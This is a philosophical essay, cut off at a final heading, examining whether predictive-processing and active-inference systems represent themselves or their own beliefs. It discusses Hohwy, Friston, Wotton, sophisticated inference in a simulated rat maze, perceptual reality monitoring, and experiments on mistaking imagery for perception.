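Nothing in the thermostat's model refers to the thermostat. The model is true when the room is at 20 degrees, even if the heater is broken and sunshine warmed the room, and false when the room is at 17. The model belongs to the thermostat without being about it, just as a person's photographs need not be photographs of her. Some philosophers would deny that a thermostat has a model at all, as they do for the governor of a steam engine, but if they are right, there is even less reason to think that the thermostat represents itself.

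A more elaborate thermostat could model itself. For example, it could estimate its heater's power from how quickly the room warmed, and start heating earlier when the estimate was low. The estimate would be false if the heater were stronger than estimated, so it would be about part of the thermostat. It would still be a first-order representation, because a heater doesn't represent anything. A metarepresentation would have to be about something like the accuracy of the thermostat's temperature estimates.

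The simple thermostat and the elaborate one are both self-evidencing, so self-evidencing can't be what gives a system a model of itself. Hohwy's account supports this, because it holds that a rudimentary system whose model carries barely any information about its environment is self-evidencing in exactly the same sense as a human brain. A system has to include its own actions in its model if it plans, but not if it only corrects deviations.

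### Hohwy's further conditions

Hohwy, in *Conscious self-evidencing* (2022), argues that self-evidencing does not suffice for consciousness. If all self-organising systems are self-evidencing and some of them are not conscious, something else must distinguish the conscious ones. Friston looks for this difference in how far into the future a system's model extends. Hohwy looks for it in several more demanding kinds of self-evidencing, which only some systems have, and matches each with a feature of conscious experience.

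Some of these kinds don't require a system to represent itself. For example, when each eye sees a different image, people experience first one image and then the other, although neither image changes. Hohwy explains this by a belief about the world, namely that it rarely stays the same for long, which gradually makes the current interpretation less credible. He also cites the proposal that dreams occur when the brain simplifies its model by pruning parameters it doesn't need. Pruning changes the model, but a brain could do it without representing the model, just as it can forget a name without having a belief about the memory.

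Hohwy argues that a system that compares plans, by contrast, must represent itself as a single cause that interacts with the world. In what he calls sophisticated inference, it also represents the beliefs it would acquire. He adds a self-model in which people infer their own bodies and character traits as hidden causes of what they observe, much as they infer the causes of other people's behaviour.

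Hohwy's treatment of metacognition is less convincing. He argues that in a changing world part of the system has to model uncertainty, and that this part is "blind to the actual causes of sensory input". It responds only to changes in the system's own uncertainty, and Hohwy suggests that it could underlie people's awareness of their own mental states. But the network with one foggy camera also computed its precision entirely from its own errors, which did not settle whether the precision was about the scene or the signal.

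His most speculative proposal, about the bare sense of existing, is that self-evidencing expresses the belief "I exist", that this belief becomes less precise when self-evidencing goes badly, and that humans may explicitly represent its precision. The thermostat gives a reason to doubt that the belief is "I exist". If someone leaves a window open and the reading stays at 15, the evidence for the thermostat's model becomes much weaker, but it is no less certain that the thermostat exists. An animal that stays far from its expected temperature will die, so "I will survive" would fit the evidence better. Unlike "I exist", someone could also believe this falsely.

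Hohwy doesn't claim that these conditions are jointly sufficient for consciousness either. He accepts that one can conceive of a creature that meets them all and has no experience.

Hohwy, in *The self-evidencing agent* (2026), distinguishes more explicitly between self-evidencing and having a model of oneself. On his account, the "self" in "self-evidencing" refers primarily to the circle in which a model explains an observation that then becomes evidence for the model. He identifies the agent with its whole internal model. The self in the ordinary sense is only a subset of the model's nodes, those that represent the causes of a person's observations that originate within her.

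On this view, people can also act to confirm or change their models of themselves. A woman who thinks of herself as punctual may confirm this belief by leaving early and arriving on time. She resembles the thermostat, except that her model includes her, and her belief is false if she is usually late. If she also believes that she has a good memory for faces, her self-model contains a metarepresentation, because this belief is about the accuracy of her memories.

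By Shea's criterion, not every belief about oneself is a metarepresentation, even if the agent is a model, as Hohwy says, and every such belief is therefore about a model. The criterion requires a metarepresentation to concern the content of what it represents. The belief that one is punctual concerns when one arrives, and would have the same truth conditions if people were not models of anything.

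### Deane on valuing one's own actions

Deane agrees that self-evidencing is too common to explain consciousness, and doesn't think that choosing actions by their expected free energy is enough either. On his account, a subject of experience also estimates how reliably its actions will bring about the outcomes it needs to survive, which he calls "subjective valuation". These estimates range from control of a single movement to a general sense of being able to cope, and the subject feels them as good or bad. He calls the valuation subjective because a system can be more or less confident in its actions than it should be.

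Deane's example of a simpler system is the nematode *C. elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons. Its nervous system predicts some of the effects of its own movements, and uses these predictions to suppress reflexes the movements would otherwise trigger. But a hungry nematode just moves faster in a random search, whereas hungry rodents, ants and bees return to places where they have found food. Deane concludes that the nematode probably has no model of what its actions will achieve in the longer term, and is therefore unlikely to be conscious.

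An estimate of one's control can be false, either about the agent or about the world. If a thermostat's heating often fails to warm the room, the heater may be weak or the window may be open. Deane's account can partly separate these cases because it includes estimates that cover many situations. For example, a pianist who can't master one piece may give it up without losing her general confidence. Similarly, if a portable heater failed in every room, the heater would most likely be at fault. An estimate that combined evidence from many rooms would therefore be more plausibly about the system than an estimate for one room.

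Such an estimate might still be about the system's power to act and not about its representations. A weak heater will fail to warm any room, even if its thermostat predicts every failure perfectly. To represent the quality of its own model, the system would have to distinguish actions that failed as predicted from actions that failed unexpectedly. Deane's estimate concerns the fit between expected and actual outcomes, so it could in principle make this distinction.

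Deane also considers people who take psychedelic drugs and report vivid experiences without a sense of self. He replies that they still evaluate how well they are doing, since they describe these states as blissful or terrifying. This reply defends the claim that valuation is essential to consciousness, but it weakens the claim that valuation is a form of self-representation. If valuation continues without a sense of self, it may represent that things are going well without representing whom they are going well for.

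### Wotton's argument from attention

In the master's thesis *The Philosopher and the Beetle*, Wotton (2024) argues that self-representation requires much less. If attention is the adjustment of precision, as Feldman and Friston proposed, then any predictive agent capable of attention can explicitly represent itself as an agent, and Wotton thinks this includes beetles.

The argument relies on the philosopher John Perry's account of what it takes to represent oneself as oneself. Perry once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realised he was that shopper. His earlier thoughts were already about the person making the mess, who was Perry, but only the realisation gave him a reason to stop and clean up.

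Perry explains the difference by what he calls a self-notion, a representation defined by where its information comes from and which actions it guides. The information comes from states that normally carry information only about the person in them. The feeling of a flushed face, for instance, normally indicates that the person feeling it is blushing. The actions, such as eating or scratching, normally affect the person who performs them. When Perry connected the shopper with his self-notion, what he knew about the shopper began to guide these actions too.

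Wotton's argument has two premises:

1. Every predictive agent capable of attention has a self-model that can be wrong.
2. If a predictive agent capable of attention has a self-model that can be wrong, it can explicitly represent itself as an agent.
3. Every predictive agent capable of attention can therefore explicitly represent itself as an agent.

Wotton supports the first premise by arguing that all action depends on movements that affect the agent's own body. Contracting a biceps bends one's own elbow, and signals from one's own arm guide the movement. Every agent that acts therefore has a self-notion, which Wotton counts as a minimal self-model. This model can be wrong because the signals can mislead, as when someone feels flushed but isn't blushing.

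The second premise depends on prediction errors about oneself. An agent whose self-model can be wrong will sometimes have such errors, such as a mismatch between the predicted and felt position of a limb. If the agent can attend, it will give more weight to the errors it expects to be precise, including some about itself. Wotton calls this attending to oneself as an agent. He adds that agents explicitly represent whatever they attend to. Following Daniel Dennett, he counts information as explicit if the system physically encodes it, the code has a meaning, and some mechanism can read it.

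In active inference, an agent has to lower the precision of signals from its limbs before it can move them. It must therefore be able to adjust the precision of signals from its own body, not just of vision.

The second premise is nevertheless the weaker one. Suppose a beetle's model predicts that a leg joint is bent at 40 degrees, and the signal from the joint indicates 50. Increasing the precision of this error gives it more weight and moves the estimate closer to 50, but the estimate is still about an angle, not about whose leg it is. The beetle doesn't need to represent whose leg it is, because its nerves already ensure that the signal comes from its own leg.

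Wotton can reply that the estimate represents the beetle by definition, because it is part of the beetle's self-notion. But then his conclusion is only that beetles have estimates of their own bodies that guide their movements and that they can make more or less precise, which is unsurprising. Wotton says that agents at first encode information about themselves only implicitly, in representations that are explicitly about their surroundings. Attention was supposed to make this information explicit. But on his account, predictions count as explicit because the brain encodes them and higher levels of the model predict them, which is equally true of predictions the agent doesn't attend to.

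The first premise also uses a very undemanding notion of a self-model. Wotton considers the objection that a robot vacuum cleaner would have a self-notion too. He answers that this doesn't matter, because his thesis concerns explicit self-notions, which have stricter requirements. This answer makes the argument depend even more on the second premise.

A robot could pass a stricter test based on Perry's story. Suppose it follows a trail of oil through a warehouse to find a leaking machine, infers that it is itself the leaking machine, and shuts down its own pump. Information about the leak, which had guided only its search, now guides how it controls itself. The inference would be false if another machine were leaking instead. Such a robot would represent itself as itself, but only as something that leaks oil, not as something that has representations.

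Wotton does not claim that beetles can think "I am a beetle", which may require language. But even his weaker conclusion contradicts what he takes to be a common intuition, that most non-human organisms represent themselves only weakly or not at all. He says readers could accept that beetles explicitly represent themselves, deny that attention is the adjustment of precision, reject Perry's theory, or hold that only some organisms are predictive agents. He tentatively suggests the last, though it would give up the broad scope that makes predictive processing attractive. If the second premise is false, however, readers can reject the conclusion without giving up either theory or limiting the scope of predictive processing.

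## Predicting one's own future states and beliefs

A beetle can correct the angle of its leg without predicting where the leg will be a minute later. Some theorists think this longer-range prediction separates minds from other self-evidencing systems. An agent that predicts what it will do, sense and believe seems to represent itself, but only some of the things it predicts are themselves representations.

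### Friston's argument from temporal thickness

Friston (2018), in *Am I Self-Conscious?*, argues that mind begins when a system's model reaches into the future. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Living things keep returning to a characteristic set of states, as a person does who gets up, drinks coffee and goes to work each day.
2. A system that does this tends to move towards its more probable states, which makes it self-evidencing, and one can describe it as performing inference.
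3. Viruses and natural selection fit this description too, but they are probably not conscious, so consciousness requires something more.
4. The consequences of an action come after the action, so a system can infer them only if its model covers a stretch of time. Friston calls this temporal thickness.
5. The further ahead a model extends, the more possible futures it contains. Friston calls this counterfactual depth.
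6. A system with such a model selects the actions after which it expects the least surprise.
7. Such a system is an agent with beliefs about the consequences of its own actions, and this is what makes it conscious.

Friston illustrates the difference with a virus and a vegan. Natural selection among viruses works through the failure of some of them, whereas a vegan chooses among several futures in her own model before any of them happens.

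Friston defends the claim about expected surprise by arguing that a system that chose otherwise could not exist. That is too strong, since a person can survive many badly chosen actions. At most, planners that survive must choose fairly well on average. The argument's final step has a larger gap. A vegan who predicts that lentils will leave her less hungry than lettuce has a belief about her stomach. Her prediction concerns her own future, but it is first-order, like the elaborate thermostat's estimate of its heater.

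It is also unclear how much Friston means to explain. He says that consciousness is "nothing more than inference about *my* future", and that self-consciousness is necessary for consciousness. At one point he makes modelling the consequences of one's actions the condition for self-consciousness as well. Later he adds that self-consciousness requires a model that distinguishes self from other, so that the agent can ask whether it or someone else caused a sensation. A solitary planner might meet the first condition but not the second, and would then not be conscious if self-consciousness is necessary for consciousness. Friston's glossary defines consciousness even more loosely, as approximate Bayesian inference, and by that definition the virus would count as conscious.

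Wiest and Puniani (2025), in *Conscious active inference I*, use temporal and counterfactual depth as their working definition of a conscious agent. The definition suits their purpose, which is to ask what sort of neural machinery could simulate futures within a few hundred milliseconds, but it is not evidence that planners are conscious.

### Counterfactual cognition

A related proposal distinguishes cognitive from non-cognitive systems without addressing consciousness. In *From allostatic agents to counterfactual cognisers*, Corcoran, Pezzulo and Hohwy (2020) compare three imaginary creatures modelled on the bacterium *E. coli*. The simplest swims straight while the nutrient supply improves and tumbles in a random direction when the supply gets worse. It has no record of where it has been, so a brief fluctuation can send it out of a rich patch.

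Another creature has an internal clock. Its surroundings cool and thicken at night, which makes swimming costly, and it comes to schedule its expensive chemical reactions for the day. It will slow down in the evening even if the evening is unusually warm. This creature anticipates the future without considering alternatives. (Corcoran and colleagues say that it has "parametric depth", by which they mean levels that track slower and slower changes, and not necessarily beliefs about precision.)

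The last creature can simulate what would happen if it tumbled in a sunny world, where nutrient patches dry up, and in a shady one. It judges which world is more like the actual one and acts accordingly. Corcoran and colleagues count only this creature as cognitive, because only it can detach itself from the present. In their account, it can also replay past decisions and consider how they might have gone, whereas Friston uses "counterfactual" only for what has not happened yet.

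They leave open which organisms qualify. Real bacteria would qualify if experiments showed that they seek information in order to plan. But the creature's simulations are about sunlight and nutrients, so it could be a cognitive agent by this criterion without representing any of its own representations. Its search for information is a more promising sign of self-representation, because information is valuable to an agent only if the agent's beliefs can change.

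### Expected free energy

In active inference, an agent scores each plan by its expected free energy, which includes the value of information. Ordinary free energy depends on inputs that have already arrived. Because a plan's consequences are still in the future, the agent averages over the inputs it would expect if it followed the plan. Whyte and colleagues point out that a reflex does not need this calculation, because it only has to bring the present input back to a set point.

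Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2020), in *Sophisticated Inference*, divide expected free energy in several equivalent ways. In a common approximation, the score of a plan π is

G(π) = −E[log P(o)] − E[D(q(s | o, π) ‖ q(s | π))].

E is the average over the outcomes o that the agent expects. P(o) encodes preferences as probabilities, so it is high for outcomes the agent seeks, such as being fed. The first term is low when the plan will probably lead to preferred outcomes. The second term subtracts the expected information gain, which is how far the outcomes would move the agent's beliefs about the hidden state s. Lower scores are better, so an agent may accept a less preferred outcome to learn something. Whyte and colleagues add a term, novelty, for what the agent would learn about the parameters of its model, such as how reliable a cue is.

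The formula involves three kinds of prediction. Suppose a rat considers walking to the end of a passage to look at a sign. It can predict its future input (the sight of the sign), its future state (being at the end of the passage and a little hungrier), and its future belief (being nearly sure where the food is). The first two predictions are first-order because they are about a physical signal and the rat's body. Only the prediction of the belief could be a metarepresentation.

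### A maze with a cue

Friston and colleagues simulate a rat in a T-shaped maze. One of the upper arms usually contains food, and the other usually gives a shock. The rat has to stay in whichever upper arm it enters. The bottom arm contains neither food nor shock, but it has a cue that indicates where the food is and is right 95% of the time.

Suppose instead that it is right 98% of the time, that the better arm gives food on 90% of visits and the worse one on 10%, and that the rat starts with no idea which is which. Its uncertainty about the better arm is 1 bit. Whichever way the cue points, the rat predicts odds of 98 to 2, which leave an uncertainty of

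−0.98 log₂ 0.98 − 0.02 log₂ 0.02 ≈ 0.14 bits.

The expected gain from the cue is therefore about 0.86 bits. The expected gain from one visit to an upper arm is only about 0.53 bits, because either arm can give food or a shock.

Friston and colleagues contrast two ways of using these numbers. An unsophisticated agent scores fixed sequences of actions. "Cue, then left" leads to food half the time, just as "left" does, so the rat's preferences don't favour looking at the cue first. If the rat is indifferent between finding nothing and an even chance of food or a shock, it looks at the cue first only because doing so is more informative.

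A sophisticated agent also works out what it would do after each result. If the cue points left, it will go left, and if the cue points right, it will go right. Its chance of food is then 0.98 × 0.9 + 0.02 × 0.1, or about 88%. In outline, the score of an action a after an outcome o is

G(o, a) = cost of the next step + E[G(o′, a′)],

where o′ is a possible next outcome and a′ is what the agent would then do. The agent applies the rule again to each a′, which produces a branching tree of futures. To keep the tree manageable, it can ignore any branch with a probability below some threshold, such as one in sixteen. Friston and colleagues describe the change as a move to asking "what would I believe about what would happen if I did that".

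The word "sophistication" comes from economics, where it means having beliefs about one's own or another's beliefs. In a game, a first-level player has beliefs about her opponent, and a second-level player has beliefs about what her opponent believes about her. *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference* (2025) extends the recursive score to such cases by making the tree alternate between the agent's actions and another agent's.

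### Does the rat represent its own belief?

A good argument for the positive proposal comes from the 2% of the rat's simulated futures in which the cue points the wrong way. In those futures the rat predicts that it will go to the wrong arm, so its predicted choice follows its predicted belief rather than the food's actual location. Similarly, when a child expects someone to look for a toy where that person wrongly thinks it is, psychologists take this as evidence that the child understands other people's beliefs.

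However, the rat's predicted choice also follows the cue. "If the cue points left, I will go left" would give the same result without mentioning a belief. The gain in information has a similar alternative description, because, as Friston and colleagues note, it is equal to the mutual information between the hidden state and its consequences. For the maze this is

Σ P(cue, food) log₂ [P(cue, food) / (P(cue) P(food))],

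where "food" stands for the better arm. The cue and the better arm agree with a probability of 0.49 on each side, and disagree with a probability of 0.01 on each side. The sum is again about 0.86 bits, and every term in it is about cues and arms. Someone could calculate it for a maze that no rat will ever enter.

The two descriptions agree because the simulated rat is an ideal reasoner by its own standards. It predicts its future belief with the same rule that it will later use to form that belief. "If the cue points left, the food is probably on the left" and "if the cue points left, I will believe that the food is probably on the left" therefore go together in every branch of the tree. In the economic case, however, a player's opponent may reason badly, so predicting the opponent's beliefs requires more than predicting the evidence.

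A forgetful rat could choose differently depending on whether it considers only the evidence or predicts its own future beliefs. Suppose it forgets the cue on 40% of its walks back from the bottom arm. Suppose also that a less reliable cue, right 90% of the time, is so close to the upper arms that the rat never forgets it. If the rat considers only the evidence, it will expect food 88% of the time with the distant cue and 82% with the near one, and choose the distant cue. If it predicts what it will believe when it has to choose an arm, it will expect food only about 73% of the time with the distant cue, and choose the near one.

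The second rat's prediction would be false if its memory turned out to be good, even if the rat was right about both cues and the food. The prediction is therefore a plausible metarepresentation by Shea's criterion, provided that the rat has not just learned from missed meals to avoid the distant cue. The rat could show that it has learned more than this by allowing for its forgetfulness in a new maze. The standard model of sophisticated inference does not need this capacity. It predicts beliefs in the sense that it calculates what the evidence would support, so it is closer to representing evidence than to representing a believer.

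Even the forgetful rat's prediction is not a reflexive state, because the rat is predicting a belief it will have only after it sees a cue.

### Chess programs, controllers and planners

Ordinary software makes the same kinds of prediction. A chess position often allows about 30 legal moves, so a program that considered every sequence of four moves would examine about 810,000 futures. It predicts its own later moves as well as its opponent's, so it has temporal and counterfactual depth. But it represents the board, and because both players can see the whole board, it need not predict any change in its beliefs about where the pieces are.

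Engineers also use model predictive control, in which a controller simulates many sequences of actions, carries out the first step of the best one, and then starts again. A heating system like this might predict a building's temperature over the next twelve hours under different schedules. The prediction includes the system's own future actions, but it is about heaters and rooms.

Friston could reply that these programs, unlike living things, do not keep themselves in existence. But a cleaning robot that plans its route to reach its charger before the battery runs out does something similar, and it too needs only first-order predictions about its position and battery. Depth and self-maintenance together are therefore not sufficient for metarepresentation.

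The closest comparison is with planners that search over belief states. A robot looking for lost keys might assign a probability to each room, calculate how those probabilities would change if it looked in the kitchen, and plan what to do next whether or not it found them there. The sophisticated rat plans in the same way. Friston and colleagues compare their recursive score with the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state by the values of the states that can follow it, and explain that their score applies the same logic to beliefs. *Branching Time Active Inference* (2021) likewise relates the recursion to dynamic programming, a standard method of planning backwards from the last step.

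For Friston and colleagues, the main difference is that expected free energy makes an agent seek information beyond what its task requires, while the older planners accept any reward function. But curiosity changes how much the agent values a predicted belief, not the content of that belief. A curious robot and an incurious one could calculate the same odds for the kitchen. Anyone who holds that sophisticated inference represents the agent's own beliefs should therefore accept that the key-finding robot represents its own beliefs too. That conclusion isn't absurd, since metarepresentation need not involve consciousness, but it means that such representation isn't unique to active inference.

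### Agents that have to infer their own actions

The simulated rat always knows which way it has just gone. *Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025) compares agents of this kind, which it calls action-aware, with agents that have to work out their past actions from what they observed. The contrast reflects an old dispute over whether the brain keeps a copy of each motor command, known as an efference copy, and uses it in later predictions, or has no access to such a copy and doesn't need one.

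Both kinds of agent had to learn to navigate simple grid worlds in two tasks. The action-unaware agents had to infer which sequence of actions best explained their observations so far before they could decide how to continue. Despite this severe disadvantage, they performed comparably to the action-aware agents.

Suppose such an agent thinks it equally likely that it has just moved left or right. It then sees a wall, which it would see 90% of the time after moving left and 30% of the time after moving right. The probability that it moved left rises to 75%. This belief is about the agent, guides its next move, and is false if it actually moved right. Oddly, then, the agent called "unaware" has the clearer representation of its own action, because it can be mistaken. The action-aware agent simply receives the correct answer. ("Aware" here refers to access to information, and has nothing to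 do with experience.)

Inferring one's own action therefore adds a first-order kind of self-representation, because the agent represents an action, such as a movement to the left, that is not itself a representation. The agent also infers which plan it is following, but in these models a plan is just a sequence of actions, even though it specifies actions that the agent has yet to take. A passenger can similarly infer which route her train is taking without any belief about what the driver has in mind.

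The grid world also doesn't require the agent to distinguish itself from others, which was Friston's additional condition for self-consciousness. If a second agent could push it, it would have to infer whether it had caused its own change of position, and it could wrongly attribute the other agent's push to its own action. That would be a new kind of error, but still one about the cause of a movement.

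### An experiment on action and awareness

In *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, Robinson, Corcoran and colleagues (2025) present a protocol for two experiments testing the hypothesis that what a person consciously perceives cannot change without active inference. They published it during data collection, so it contains predictions but no results.

The experiments use motion-induced blindness, an illusion in which a stationary object away from the centre of gaze seems to vanish while a pattern moves across the screen. Participants press a button when the object, a photograph of a face, seems to vanish. In the active condition, a cue then prompts them to look at the place where the face was. In the passive condition, they keep their eyes still while the whole display moves to replay an earlier eye movement, bringing the face to the centre of vision as before. The images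 on the retina should therefore match in the two conditions.

In one experiment, participants report when the face reappears, and the hypothesis predicts that it will reappear sooner in the active condition. In the other, the face disappears from the screen once it comes within a certain distance of the centre of gaze. The experimenters adjust this distance to find the point at which people see the face half the time. The hypothesis predicts that active viewers will still notice the face when it disappears further out. The experimenters plan to test 55 people in laboratories in Melbourne and Jena.

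Robinson and colleagues say that equal times in the two conditions, or slower reappearance in the active one, would be strong evidence against the hypothesis. The predicted result would support it less decisively. The protocol is part of a collaboration with proponents of two rival theories, integrated information theory and neurorepresentationalism. Under both theories, eye movements might also speed reappearance, for example through arousal. The experimenters will measure pupils and heartbeats to adjust for arousal. But arousal and attention count as mental actions in active inference, so its defenders could take an effect of arousal as support for their theory too.

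The passive condition also reduces active inference without removing it, because people can shift their attention while their eyes are still. A difference between the conditions would show that action helps people become aware of a face, but not that they need it to. It would reveal even less about temporal depth, because looking at a face requires predicting only a fraction of a second ahead and neither condition varies how far ahead people plan. Participants need to predict what they will see after moving their eyes, which they could do without predicting what they will believe.

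## Perceptual reality monitoring and higher-order state-space models compared with precision

A rat that simulates walking to the end of a passage must not conclude that it is already there. Precision doesn't obviously prevent this mistake, because it measures how much a signal varies, not whether the signal comes from the senses. Two theories of consciousness, perceptual reality monitoring and the higher-order state-space model, describe similar probabilistic computations that estimate something closer to the signal's source.

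### Why imagination needs a monitor

Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea (2026), in *Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?*, consider someone who imagines whether a couch will fit through her front door. A second perceptual system just for imagining would need its own copy of everything she has learned about how objects look and move. Copying only the picture of the couch would not be enough, just as a photograph of a video game can't be used to work out what happens next. Imagining with the perceptual system itself takes fewer resources, and brains seem to do this. Fleming and Dijkstra (2026), in *A neuronal basis for mental imagery*, discuss recordings from single human neurons in which imagining an object reactivated part of the code for seeing it.

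The drawback is that activity in the perceptual system no longer shows whether there is a couch. Dijkstra and colleagues argue that no single cue always distinguishes imagery from perception. Imagined scenes usually have less detail, but some tasks, such as imagining how an unfamiliar food would taste, need fine detail. People often control their imagery deliberately, but they also control their attention during perception, and some images come to mind involuntarily. The brain therefore has to weigh several cues, and weigh them differently in different tasks.

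### The discriminator

The neuroscientist Hakwan Lau developed perceptual reality monitoring, a higher-order theory. Michel's *The perceptual reality monitoring theory* starts from the fact that neurons that respond to faces also fire when there is no face. They may fire because of random noise or because the person is remembering or expecting a face. The theory therefore proposes a mechanism, the discriminator, that assesses whether a signal reflects the world before the signal can affect beliefs.

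The discriminator's most important cue is probably the signal-to-noise ratio, which is how far the current activity exceeds the usual noise. It may also use the signal's predictability and whether the signal changes with the person's intentions. Its output contains something like a pointer in programming, which gives the memory address of data without copying the data. If the representation of a red dot is at address 101, the output might mean "101 reflects the world as it is right now" or "101 is internally generated". According to the theory, a person consciously sees the dot only if the discriminator sends her belief system a pointer to the dot's representation. She will then be strongly disposed to believe that the dot is there, even if she knows it isn't.

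Michel uses the discriminator to explain blindsight, in which people with damage to the primary visual cortex can respond to things they say they cannot see. Suppose that before the damage, a light raised activity by 4 against noise with a standard deviation of 2. After the damage, it raises activity by 1 against noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The ratio is 2 in both cases, but a discriminator that still used the old noise level would calculate a ratio of 0.5 and classify the light's signal as noise. The opposite error, underestimating the noise, could explain why people more often report seeing absent stimuli when their visual cortex was more excitable beforehand. It could also explain why adding noise to the visual cortex in one experiment made people less accurate but more confident.

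The discriminator's assumption about noise is a precision estimate, so these cases would also fit a simpler theory in which the brain misjudges precision and monitors nothing else. Images that vanish despite a strong signal are better evidence for a monitor. An image that moves with the eye usually fades from view, and external objects rarely move that way. In motion-induced blindness, the object that vanishes stays still while everything around it moves, much as a blind spot would. Michel suggests that the discriminator rejects both signals because they resemble signals that the visual system itself produces.

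### The parallel with adversarial networks

The discriminator takes its name from generative adversarial networks, in which one network, the generator, produces artificial data and another, the discriminator, tries to distinguish them from real data. *Beyond the reducing valve* compares the two to a forger and a connoisseur. Gershman (2019), in *The Generative Adversarial Brain*, proposes that the visual system is the generator, and that people experience something as real when the discriminator accepts it.

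In the version that Gershman describes, the generator works in two directions. It infers hidden causes z from a real input x, and it also imagines causes and generates the input they would produce. The discriminator receives x and z together and estimates the probability D that the input was real. Training adjusts the two networks in opposite directions on the quantity

E[log D(x, z)] for real inputs + E[log(1 − D(x, z))] for generated ones.

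If the discriminator gives real inputs a 90% probability of being real and generated ones 10%, the total is about −0.21. If it gives both 50%, the total is about −1.39. The discriminator learns to raise the total and the generator to lower it. When half the examples are real, the best possible discriminator outputs r/(r + g), where r and g are the probabilities of the example under the real and generated distributions. An example three times as probable under the real distribution as under the generated one therefore gets 75%.

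The parallel is weakest at the end of training. Engineers want a generator so good that the discriminator performs at chance, but a person whose discriminator performed at chance would be unable to tell imagination from reality. A brain's monitor would need evidence that the generator could not imitate, perhaps a record of the person's intention to imagine something. Gershman calls his discussion of psychology and neuroscience "rampantly speculative" and leaves open how neurons could learn in this way.

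### Inferring that something is there

The higher-order state-space model concerns a simpler judgement. Fleming (2020), in *Awareness as inference in a higher-order state space*, proposes that when people report being aware of something, they are reporting an inference about whether their perceptual model has any content. The model has three variables. A is the awareness state, either "present" or "absent". W is the perceptual content, such as a left-tilted or right-tilted pattern, and X is the sensory input. A affects W, and W affects X:

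p(A, W, X) = p(A) p(W | A) p(X | W).

To decide whether anything is present, the system adds up the possible contents:

p(A | x) ∝ p(A) Σ p(W | A) p(x | W).

In one of Fleming's simulations, the input has two features, one for each tilt. Their average values are (1.5, 0.5) for a left-tilted pattern, (0.5, 1.5) for a right-tilted one and (0.5, 0.5) for nothing, and each feature has a variance of 1. Suppose that a pattern is present half the time, with either tilt equally likely, and that the input is (1, 0). Up to a common constant, the likelihood of this input is 0.78 for left, 0.29 for right and 0.78 for nothing. The average for the two tilts is 0.53, so the probability that a pattern is present is 0.53/(0.53 + 0.78), or about 41%. For an input of (2.5, 1.5), it is about 75%.

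In both cases, the odds favour left over right by 73% to 27%, so the system would be equally able to guess the tilt. But it would report seeing nothing in the first case and something in the second, which is a mild form of what happens in blindsight.

A flat model with three options and prior probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25% would give the same 41% and 75%, so these numbers don't depend on having two levels. The levels do affect how much the system's beliefs change. "Present" covers many possible contents and "absent" covers only one, so in Fleming's simulations, beliefs about content changed more when the model reported seeing something. He suggests that this could explain "global ignition", the widespread brain activity that often accompanies reports of seeing. Beliefs about presence itself changed by similar amounts whether or not the model reported seeing something.

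The model therefore predicts that some brain activity signals absence as strongly as presence. Fleming cites a study in which monkeys reported whether a faint shape had appeared. One group of prefrontal neurons responded when the monkeys decided "seen" and another when they decided "unseen", with similar strength and timing. This counts against a version of global workspace theory on which the prefrontal cortex stays quiet when nothing is seen. But the study predates the model, and neurons that signal the absence of a shape need not signal the absence of a perception.

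### Mistaking imagery for perception

In 1910 the psychologist Mary Cheves West Perky asked people to imagine objects on a wall while she secretly projected faint pictures of the same objects there. They mistook the pictures for their own imagery. Recent experiments have mostly found the opposite, that people mistake their imagery for something they are seeing.

Dijkstra, Mazor and colleagues (2021), in *Mistaking imagination for reality*, had people look for faint striped patterns in visual noise, sometimes while imagining them. Among 96 people, imagining the pattern raised false reports of it by 11 percentage points and correct reports by 6. In a second experiment, 98 other people knew whether the pattern would appear on 20% or 80% of trials, and the effect was about the same size in both cases. In a third experiment, with 36 people, imagery made people readier to report a pattern only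 if the imagined stripes had the same tilt as the pattern they were looking for. But false reports rose by about 5 points whichever tilt people imagined, so distraction may explain some of them. The effect was larger in people who thought imagery had influenced their answers, and some may have been responding as they thought the experimenters wanted.

People who know that real patterns may appear will look out for them. Dijkstra and Fleming (2023), in *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination*, therefore gave each participant only one trial with a real pattern. The 272 participants in the final sample imagined tilted stripes ten times while watching noise. On the last trial, a faint pattern, tilted either the same way as the imagined stripes or the opposite way, gradually appeared without warning. The participants rated how vivid their imagery had been and then said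 whether a real pattern had been on the screen.

The experiment compared three models. Let X be the strength of the perceived signal, V the strength of the imagined one and α a constant. A person judges the pattern real if P exceeds a threshold, where

separate signals: P = X,

Perky's effect: P = αX − V,

mixed signals: P = αX + V.

When the tilts matched, 41% of people judged the pattern real, compared with 25% when they differed. Among people whose tilts matched, those who judged the pattern real had rated their imagery as more vivid (3.1 out of 5, compared with 2.2). Only the mixing model predicts both results. In a second experiment with no real pattern, about 40 of 339 people still reported one. Their imagery had been more vivid than the others' (2.8, compared with 2.3).

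In a 2025 imaging study, Dijkstra and others looked for the mixed signal in the brain. Live Science's *Strikingly simple 'dial' in the brain may help it distinguish imagination from reality* reports that 26 people tried to detect faint diagonal lines while imagining lines. Activity in the fusiform gyrus, a visual region on the underside of the brain, rose for both seen and imagined lines, and when it was strong enough, people tended to judge the lines real. The anterior insula appeared to be involved in turning the strength of this activity into a yes-or-no judgment. Scientific American's *How the Brain Tells Imagination from Reality* explains that such a system could fail because the signal is too strong or the threshold too low, and either fault might contribute to hallucinations.

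Nakamura and Lau (2025), in *Perceptual metacognition beyond confidence*, interpret the result as higher brain regions monitoring signals in the fusiform gyrus, which fits perceptual reality monitoring. Peters and Azimi Asrari distinguish the two theories by how many dimensions the higher-order state has. The state-space model has one, signal strength, while perceptual reality monitoring adds another for whether the signal is real or imagined. A single scale of strength therefore fits the state-space model at least as well.

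Ekhlasi, Olsson and colleagues (2026) are trying to test this difference in *How does your brain know what's real?*. They applied machine learning to two public sets of brain scans from people who saw and imagined objects, to find regions whose activity differed between the two, whatever the object was. The candidate regions are in the dorsomedial prefrontal, dorsal parietal and left ventral occipital cortex. They have not yet tested whether the signal in these regions is independent of vividness. Independence would favour perceptual reality monitoring.

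### High precision with an imagined source

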